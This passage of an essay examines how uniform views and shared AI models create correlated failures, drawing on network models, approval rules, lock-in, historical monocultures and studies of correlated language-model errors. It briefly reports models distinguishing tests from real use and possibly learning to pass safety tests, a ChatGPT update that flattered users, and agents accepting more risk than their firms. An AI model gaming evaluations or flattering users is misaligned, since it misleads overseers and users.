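Research on the gravest AI dangers somewhat resembles that case, since few people do it and they have little data, although nobody knows how far apart the available options are. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn against matching the models to real situations this way, because the models are too idealised to tell which real quantity corresponds to which setting. Small changes to the model can also reverse the result. The complete network can do better than the ring if researchers sometimes try options they don't currently favour, or if some participants care only about winning others over to their view. The second possibility is a reasonable concern when companies study the safety of their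 own products.

They advise recruiting more researchers, collecting more data, or getting people to test options they don't believe in. Across the models, these measures worked better than limiting communication between researchers. A single well-run organisation could pay for all three, so none of them requires many institutions. But temporary disagreement helped a community avoid discarding good theories in all the models, which counts against any institution that asks its staff to agree early.

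### When people want to agree

The researchers in those models care only about which option is better. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave them a second motive, the wish to act like their colleagues. If a researcher's neighbours include a people who chose option A and b people who chose option B, the researcher values A at

k(a − b) + (expected success rate of A)

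and values B in the same way with a and b swapped. The number k measures how much the researcher cares about fitting in.

Ten simulated researchers on random networks chose between two options with success rates of 50% and 55%. When k, the strength of their wish to conform, was very small, all ten adopted the better option 96% of the time. When k was 0.1, they did so 55% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Conformity reduced accuracy more when there were more options. Among five options, researchers with k = 0.5 found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as by picking at random, while those with no wish to conform found it more than 88% of the time.

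Conformity can also hide disagreement. At k = 1, all the researchers acted alike in 99% of runs but held the same belief in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to Charles Maitland, an 18th-century physician who had overseen a successful inoculation against smallpox in Turkey but hesitated to perform one in front of his English colleagues. Counting how many institutions follow a practice can therefore overstate how many of their experts believe in it.

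In the simulations, conformity matters less when the better option is much better, because researchers then lose more by going along with the group. But according to the paper, real people often don't suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. When Viennese doctors refused to wash their hands in the 1840s, it was their patients who died of childbed fever. This problem is extreme for catastrophic risks. A lab's mistaken theory of AI safety may produce no bad results for years, and when it does, most of the people harmed will be outside the lab.

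Having separate camps doesn't necessarily help, because rival institutions expose each other's errors only if they take each other's evidence seriously. The same pair's *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models people who can all see one another's evidence but discount evidence from those who disagree with them. They form factions whose members agree with one another even on unrelated questions, and their beliefs generally become less accurate.

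### Exploring, exploiting and the value of being different

Every organisation has to divide its effort between using what it already knows and looking for something better. James March called this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to shift towards it even when exploration would serve them better in the long run.

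March illustrated the problem with a simulated organisation that has a shared code of beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code, and the code is gradually updated to match the beliefs of members who know more than it contains. If newcomers adopt the code quickly, everyone soon agrees, and the code stops improving because no member has different beliefs to add. The organisation ends up knowing more if newcomers adopt the code slowly. Moderate staff turnover also helps when newcomers conform quickly, because new arrivals know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to duplicate the code. A concentrated institution can therefore keep learning if it is slow to train people out of their own views.

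March also considered rivals competing to come first. As the number of rivals grows, being good on average helps less and being unusual helps more, because only an exceptional result will win. Competition can therefore encourage exploration, but it can equally encourage gambles, and his argument applies to bold research programmes and reckless product launches alike.

A group's success also depends on how its members copy one another. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members always copy the best available solution can do worse than groups whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The second kind of group keeps several approaches in use for longer. If every AI company copies the market leader's safety methods, the industry may improve quickly and then stop improving.

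Lu Hong and Scott Page used a simulation to test the value of variety in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 around a circle, each representing how good a solution is. A solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. When no step helps, the solver is stuck and the next member of the group takes over. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average of about 92.6, while groups of ten chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

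Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. It assumes that whenever a solution can be improved, at least one solver in the population can improve it. A large enough random group will then include someone who can improve any solution short of the best, so the group always reaches the best one. The group of top performers, meanwhile, ends up as copies of a single solver, who sometimes gets stuck on a worse solution. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, objects that the conclusion is nearly built into the assumptions, and that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, not diversity.

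In reply to the point about randomness, Daniel Singer argued in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection helps because it produces a group with different methods, so diversity is still the explanation. This seems right about the simulation, but using the theorem to guide policy still requires showing that, in a real field, someone can always improve on the current answer.

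Another criticism is that the circle's values are random, so skill at one such problem is little evidence of skill at another, and the top performers have no real expertise. When other modellers made neighbouring solutions similar in quality, the result often reversed and the ablest solvers won. Zollman concludes in his review of the field that variety matters in hard problems but hardly at all in easy ones. He also reports several experiments in which limiting what people could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's performance.

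AI safety is presumably a hard problem, which favours a diverse group. But the solvers in Hong and Page's model can immediately tell whether a new solution is better than the old one. Researchers can't do this with proposals for aligning advanced AI, so a diverse group may produce many ideas and still pick the wrong one.

### Who may say yes

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of deciding which ideas go ahead. In what they called a polyarchy, a project needs only one reviewer's approval, while in a hierarchy it needs every reviewer's approval.

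Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Sound projects that pass | Unsound projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 90% | 20% |
| Either reviewer may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 81% | 4% |

Which rule is better depends on what each mistake costs. Let s be the share of projects that are sound, G the gain from a sound project and L the loss from an unsound one. Letting either reviewer approve admits 18 percentage points more of the sound projects and 32 points more of the unsound ones, so it is the better rule when

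0.18 × s × G > 0.32 × (1 − s) × L

If half of all projects are sound, approval from either reviewer should be enough when the gain is more than about 1.8 times the loss. Otherwise, both should have to approve. Using a single reviewer never beats the better of these two rules, because its results are exactly halfway between theirs.

The answer changes when losses are catastrophic. If an unsound project does 100 times as much harm as a sound one does good, both reviewers should have to approve unless more than 99.4% of projects are sound. If fewer than about 83% are sound, too many unsound projects would get through even with two approvals, and it would be better to approve nothing.

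The gap between the rules widens with more reviewers. If any one of ten reviewers can approve a project, 89% of unsound projects pass. If all ten must approve, practically no unsound projects pass, but only 35% of sound ones do. If the reviewers all make the same mistakes, the rule makes no difference, because 90% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones pass either way.

People who ask for many institutions may want several bodies that can each approve a project, or several that can each block one. Both arrangements rely on more than one independent judgement, but they suit different decisions. Research benefits from several funders who can each approve a proposal, because a bad proposal usually wastes a grant, whereas a good one that nobody funds might have produced a method that worked. It makes sense to let several bodies each block the release of a model's weights if the model could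 help someone build a biological weapon, and the same applies to research that is itself dangerous. A competitive AI market without outside approval lets every lab approve its own projects. That suits most research, but it leaves no lab able to block another's dangerous release.

### Is research on catastrophic risk too narrow?

Research on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, may itself lack a variety of views. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on these risks at Oxford and Cambridge respectively, argued that one school of thought, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominates the field. It combines transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology), a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests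 of future generations.

They object that few people hold this outlook, yet it shapes what the field counts as a catastrophe and which remedies it considers. Their complaint is not that the outlook is false. They also criticise the field for vague definitions, for neglecting methods from established risk research, and for considering dangerous remedies. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes might happen from the ethics of extinction, recruiting more widely, and giving the public a say in policy recommendations.

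Cremer wrote in an accompanying forum post that senior scholars had said privately that people who criticised the field's central figures could lose their funding. The post is one side's account of a quarrel, but if it is accurate, this matters more than the philosophical dispute. It would mean that people were keeping their views to themselves, as in Maitland's case, and would suggest that a few funders had become reviewers whose approval every project needed. Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning implies that this is the wrong rule for research ideas.

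Later studies of AI safety researchers partly support the complaint. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how a community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew through career advice, online forums, forecasting and prize competitions. Such channels tend to attract people who already share the organisers' concerns. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship at major AI conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Weatherall and O'Connor's factions could form under these conditions, although co-authorship doesn't show whether people read or believe each other's work.

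Defenders of the field argue that specialists agree because of the evidence, not groupthink, just as astronomers agree about the orbits of asteroids. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives this some support. The experts who were least worried about catastrophe also tended to be the least familiar with the field's main ideas. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. But the survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people seek out the arguments.

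A better test is whether people who start from different positions agree after seeing the same evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who built their careers outside the AI safety community, both became much more worried around 2023, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, did not.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic test. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed, so this doesn't show how ordinary experts would react. But both groups saw the same arguments and still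 ended up more than a hundredfold apart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence by itself produces agreement.

If shared starting assumptions explain much of the agreement among a hundred AI safety researchers, their consensus is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently, as the jury theorem would lead us to expect. The same is true of agreement among the sceptics. A narrow community can still be right, so none of this shows that the dominant school is wrong about AI.

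Preserving variety can also do a field more harm than good. Zollman found that the networks that preserve it are slow, so a community that expects dangerous AI within a few years has a good reason to settle on its best guess and get to work. But its members might all be wrong about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

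## How one worldview becomes infrastructure and what happens when it is wrong

A research community's best guess becomes harder to revise once it moves beyond papers, as companies build products on it and governments write it into law.

Suppose a lab believes that the gravest danger from AI is a novice who uses a model to make a weapon. The lab builds this belief into its refusal rules, its pre-release tests and its policy on who may use its strongest models. A hospital software company that builds on one of those models adopts the lab's judgements, usually without seeing them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), customers know so little because developers keep some faults confidential and are unaware of others, and some faults appear only when components from different companies are combined. An AI agent may also accept more risk than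 the firm using it would, and the firm will struggle to notice.

Rivals and regulators may then copy the lab. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to test models for certain dangerous abilities and to add safeguards before a model passed set thresholds. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for such frameworks in July 2025. In September 2025, two years after Anthropic published its policy, a California law, SB 53, made them compulsory for the largest developers. The approach also spread through hiring. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, hired its chief technology officer from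 OpenAI and its chief scientist from Google DeepMind.

These frameworks rely on testers finding a dangerous ability in time, which has become harder now that more models can distinguish a test from real use. A lab that lost faith in testing could rewrite its own policy quickly, but California would have to amend a law. This doesn't make the frameworks a mistake, since they differ in their details and nobody has proposed an obviously better alternative.

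Under some laws, the rules that apply to a model also depend on how much compute was used to train it. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may stop working, because developers can now improve a model by giving it more compute while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. The EU's lawmakers partly anticipated this and let the European Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

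### Why early choices stick

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained lock-in with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model applies to products that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. As an AI model becomes popular, for instance, more programmers learn its quirks and more tools work with it.

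In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two products:

value to a customer = own liking for the product + r × (number of earlier customers)

Suppose half the customers rate product A at 10 and product B at 8, the other half rate them the other way round, and r is 0.4. At first everyone chooses their favourite. But once A is six customers ahead, its lead adds 2.4 points (6 × 0.4) to its rating, which outweighs the 2 points by which some customers prefer B. From then on, everyone chooses A. One product or the other gets this far ahead after 36 customers on average, and nobody can predict which.

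Now suppose A is 100 customers ahead and B's maker improves B by 3 points. Everyone would be better off if they moved to B together. But A's following is worth 40 points to the next customer, so that customer chooses A.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that inferior designs often stick. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence against the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of such a design, was very weak. They also thought that the owner of a much better product can profit by paying people to switch. This objection partly applies to AI models, since a rival lab can offer discounts and the big cloud providers already sell several companies' models side by side. It applies less to a safety standard, because nobody owns the better standard or earns much by persuading the world to adopt it.

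### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Lock-in can do harm even when the common choice is also the most accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms may each gain individually by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, yet end up worse off when both adopt it than if neither had.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that a vendor offers to both. The two staffs make mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

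A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 to either firm. A ranking is either correct or overlooks the best candidate and puts her last. Each firm's staff get it right 80% of the time, and the algorithm gets it right 95% of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is then:

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 7.80 | 7.80 |
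| Only firm 1 | 8.25 | 7.65 |
| Both firms | 7.75 | 7.75 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and each gets 7.75 instead of 7.80. When the firms rely on their own staff, the best candidate goes without a job only if both staffs overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When they share the algorithm, a single mistake leaves her without a job, and that happens 5% of the time.

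With these numbers, the firms fall into the trap only if the algorithm is about 93% to 96% accurate. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by keeping its own staff, and above it, sharing the algorithm does no harm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem gives two conditions under which such a trap must exist. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the firms' staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose to use and that would leave them worse off. The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not in all. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

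The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in a more general version of the model, firms that each pursue their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

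That guarantee is less comforting for catastrophic risk because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than not. A safety test might not do this if dangerous models have learned to pass it. The second is that no hire does more harm than good. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that without this assumption, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

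### Corn, Windows and CrowdStrike

The theorem describes losses on ordinary days, when nothing unusual has happened. Monocultures are better known for their bad days.

In 1970, about 85% of the corn in the United States had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. To produce hybrid seed, growers have to stop some plants from fertilising themselves, and they used to pay workers to pull off the tassels by hand. Plants with this "Texas" cytoplasm made no working pollen, which saved the labour. Seed companies sold many different hybrids, but most of them shared this cytoplasm. The gene that disabled their pollen also made the plants sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Wind carried the spores north from Florida to the Midwest within one growing season. The blight destroyed about 15% of the national crop, worth roughly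 $1 billion, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything.

Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness in 1961, but American breeders took it for a local problem. Because the older seed still existed, seed companies could return to ordinary cytoplasm and hand labour after the epidemic, and they grew extra seed in warmer places over the winter. The national yield fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970 and recovered to 88 in 1971, helped by weather that was less favourable to the fungus. In *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), the National Academy of Sciences warned that most other major American crops were similarly uniform.

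An attack on a software flaw can spread faster than spores. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. David Moore and colleagues estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 computers, knocked out cash machines and disrupted flights. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it was soon reinfected unless someone installed Microsoft's fix, which had been available for six months. The Blaster worm, which exploited a flaw in Windows, followed in August, less than four weeks after Microsoft had released a fix.

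That September, the security expert Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that the underlying problem was Microsoft's dominance of the market. More than nine in ten personal computers ran Windows, so one flaw exposed nearly all of them, and Microsoft had tied its products together so tightly that customers could hardly switch. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that worked for Microsoft.

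Governments did not impose such a limit. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004 and later made each computer arrange programs differently in memory, so that an attack that worked on one machine often failed on the next. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture with this kind of automatic variety is a sensible defence. But in 2017, the WannaCry worm still infected more than 200,000 Windows computers, two months after Microsoft had released a fix.

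On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to catch intruders. The update made the software read 21 pieces of data when it had only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once, without trying it on a few first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it understates the damage because they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

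Many of the crashed computers could not receive the corrected file because they crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to delete the bad file from each one by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected systems were running again after six days and about 99% after ten. It has since released such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they install them.

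### How other industries depend on a few AI models

Bengio and colleagues find that a small number of models, most of them American or Chinese, already support applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of these models can therefore affect several industries at once, and separately developed models may share weaknesses. Each model has so many uses that testing it for all of them beforehand is very difficult. Fixing a model after release can also disrupt the work of everyone who relies on it.

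Shelby (2026) recounts in *The AI Resilience Gap* that in April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible threat to the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, took a similar view, and in January 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began a review that raised the same issue for retail finance. The Treasury can already place suppliers under direct supervision if their failure would threaten financial stability. Dependence was still modest when the regulators last measured it. In a November 2024 survey, about three quarters of British financial firms used AI, but only a sixth of the uses involved large, general-purpose "foundation models".

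Shelby mainly argues that a firm can do everything that rules on trustworthy AI require and still have no way to carry on if its supplier fails. His example of a bank's credit model also shows how a failure can go unnoticed. As the bank begins to attract a new type of customer, the model's judgements gradually get worse, but it still scores every application on time, so the monitoring system reports no problem. When CrowdStrike's update failed, by contrast, millions of blue screens made the failure obvious within minutes.

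Insurers worry about losses that hit many customers at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They estimate that a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many of the contributors work in insurance and would benefit from a larger market, but they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at an AI model provider. Businesses that adopt a popular model may therefore have to bear the losses themselves if it fails.

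### What a common system does better

Sharing a system also has advantages, because the provider can repair it for everyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and hundreds of millions of people got the older version back without doing anything. If thousands of companies had been running their own modified copies, many would have kept the fault for months.

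However, the same central control had delivered the fault to everyone. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its formal tests and user trials looked good, but none of those tests measured flattery.

A common system is also easier to study. Raghavan, who co-wrote the theorem about shared algorithms, has since defended them in part. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct when one algorithm determines who gets hired than when the result depends on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. They also reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one, although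 they may be different people. This reasoning does not extend to blights or computer crashes, where the number of people harmed is not fixed.

Hedden and Raghavan's most interesting proposal is to build variety into the common system. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. The firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates of the candidates. They did almost as well when each firm used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single one. A regulator could likewise combine several different safety tests into one standard. But somebody has to pay for the separate estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

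Perhaps the strongest objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop trying alternatives, as the researchers in Zollman's model did when they gave up on the better treatment. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her to anyone. An algorithm can avoid this problem by favouring candidates it has little data on, but recruiters want the best person now and have little reason to accept experiments that mainly help others.

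Popular software can attract more scrutiny, as defenders of common systems also argue, but popularity doesn't guarantee it. OpenSSL is free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt traffic. In 2012, its maintainers released a version with a flaw, later named Heartbleed, that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Nobody reported it for two years, during which around half a million secure websites became vulnerable. OpenSSL's users assumed that somebody else was checking the code, while the project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

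### When a shared system is brittle

Sharing a system doesn't by itself increase the average amount of harm. Suppose any system has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If everyone uses one system, there is a 5% chance each year that a fault affects everyone. If people divide evenly among five systems that fail independently, faults still affect an average of 5% of people each year, but the chance of everyone being affected in the same year drops to about 3 in 10 million.

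The single system is therefore worse only if losses do more damage when they happen together, as they often do. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital, but not if every hospital has the same fault. If harm grows with the square of the share of people affected, expected harm is 0.05 with one system and about 0.012 with five. The single system would then be better only if central testing and repair cut its yearly chance of a fault from 5% to below about 1.2%.

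The harm from a shared flaw depends on how soon people notice it, whether they have a substitute, and how long it takes to reverse.

| Failure | When people noticed | Substitute | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn blight | Nine years after the first warning | Older seed, in short supply | One to two growing seasons |
| Slammer worm | Within minutes | Other database software, too slow to install in an emergency | Hours to days |
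| CrowdStrike update | Within minutes | Paper and manual work | About ten days for nearly all machines |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Within days | Rival chatbots | A few days |

A shared system is brittle when people notice its flaw late, have nothing to replace it with and need a long time to undo it. If even one of these conditions is missing, the damage is usually smaller. The blight caused only one terrible harvest because ordinary seed still existed. An outage at a large AI provider would be obvious at once, and many customers could switch to a rival within days if they had prepared. A mistaken belief about how to make AI safe could meet all three conditions. It might produce no visible failure for years, rivals might have copied it, and laws and professional training might depend on it.

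In the model freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents choose carriers for companies that need goods moved, and on the first day they overwhelmingly agree on which ones to use. Whether that agreement lasts depends on how prices, capacity and ratings respond to their choices. If a popular carrier fills up and raises its prices, the agents have a reason to switch. A safety standard has no price that rises as more people rely on it, so regulators would have to create a similar correction deliberately, for example by giving a rule an expiry date.

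A second supplier is also a weaker safeguard if its model was trained on the same data as the first. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one dataset will all fail the same person. If the mistakes come from chance variation in training, retraining can produce a model that gets that person right. But if the data contain nobody like that person, every model may fail in the same way. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a rare group. A random dataset of 1,000 people leaves the group out entirely 37% of the time, and training more models on that dataset cannot supply the missing information. A dataset three times as large leaves the group out only 5% of the time.

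## Do competing AI companies fail in different ways?

AI companies seldom say exactly what they trained a model on, so outsiders can't easily check how much two rival models have in common. But outsiders can give both models the same questions and see whether the mistakes match.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for more than 350 models. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

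Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match 33% of the time. Pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the random rate to 12.7%, but pairs matched 42.3% of the time.

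Using models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Models of similar size were also more alike, and on Hugging Face a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. Accuracy had a large effect on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation better than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. The best models from two rival companies could therefore be more alike there than two mediocre models from one company. Accuracy had a smaller effect on Hugging Face.

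Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The résumé ratings show how this similarity could affect job applicants. If 20 employers each ranked applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of those were presumably poor candidates. Variety still helped employers, who hired the best candidates least often when they all used one model. They did best with the latest models from several companies, which were more alike than randomly chosen models but also more accurate.

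*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that when models write software, the stronger ones fail in more distinct ways. It scores how much two models' failures overlap, with 0 being the overlap expected if they failed independently. The most similar pair, two weaker models, scored 2.40. The least similar pair scored 0.80, so even those two models failed together more often than independent programs would.

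### How much agreement is too much?

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of the models that err choose one of the three wrong options, and 12.5% choose each of the other two. When two independent models both err, they will then choose the same wrong answer 0.75^2 + 2 × 0.125^2 = 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the Helm figure.

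Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turn this into a general objection. (Garg also worked on the study they criticise.) To claim that models agree too much, an analyst needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. If two models have accuracies p and q, the simplest baseline is

P(both right or both wrong) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If two models are each right on 70% of questions, by this formula they should agree 58% of the time. But suppose each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the questions and 45% right on a hard half. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, and they still err independently on any given question, but they now agree 70.5% of the time.

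| Baseline | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses overall accuracy only | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| Allows for easy and hard questions | 55.25% | 15.25% | 70.5% |

An analyst who saw 70.5% agreement would report a monoculture using the first baseline but not the second. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards, most of the apparent excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative.

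However, a question is only hard relative to some group of models. Suppose a third model, built differently, gets 95% of both halves right. The "hard" questions then look like a weakness that the first two models share. Jo and colleagues found this in the Helm data. When they compared OpenAI's models only with one another, the models looked unrelated. As they added other companies' models, OpenAI's began to look similar. A blind spot common to every model would therefore look like a set of very hard questions, which makes monoculture difficult to measure where it is strongest.

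Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement consistent with independence. They advise analysts to justify their baseline in advance and to try several. On Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all alike. On Hugging Face, whose models come from a wider range of developers, two clusters remained that seemed to reflect the models' developers and families. They conclude that at least some monoculture exists there.

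This objection affects the explanation for why the models fail together more than the danger when they do. In the example, both models are wrong on 15.25% of questions whichever baseline the analyst uses, and a hospital that used one to check the other would miss every case where they gave the same wrong answer. The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because a different kind of model can help with questions that are hard only for models built in the usual way, but not with questions that are hard for everyone.

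### When every model is wrong

In a best-shot problem, where one success is enough, what matters is how often all the models fail together, and how often pairs of them fail together doesn't settle that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs had predicted only about 2%.

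A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of problems defeat every model, and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest. With m models,

P(all fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m

The result is 24% for one model, 8.8% for two and 5.8% for three. After that it hardly falls, because adding more similar models can't bring it below 5%. The hidden flaw in a shared safety method had the same effect on the four labs discussed earlier.

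Chen's paper is a preprint by one person at a company, and 17 problems are few enough that the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A faulty answer key would also look like a shared failure. The result also depended on whether the questions were multiple choice. On a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on the same 10. With enough models, at least one will guess the right option, so multiple-choice leaderboards can hide gaps that all the models share.

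The provider made only a modest difference here too. On a mixture of tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from one company and 0.46 between models from different companies. Statisticians convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent sources:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

By this formula, four models from one company are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and four from different companies to about 1.7. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no failures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models was 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

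Chen also found evidence in favour of variety. The best single model solved 83.6% of the maths problems, but someone who always knew which model to trust could have solved 94.8%. Knowing which to trust is difficult, however. On another set of tests, Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question, and none clearly beat always using the best one. Letting three models vote usually did worse than relying on the best of the three. Diverse groups of researchers also have difficulty knowing whose answer to trust.

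### A better guide than the company's name

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to tell which models will fail independently. Drawing on earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues, they start from the view that models from different providers may still fail together. They argue that independence depends on how much the processes that generate the models' answers differ.

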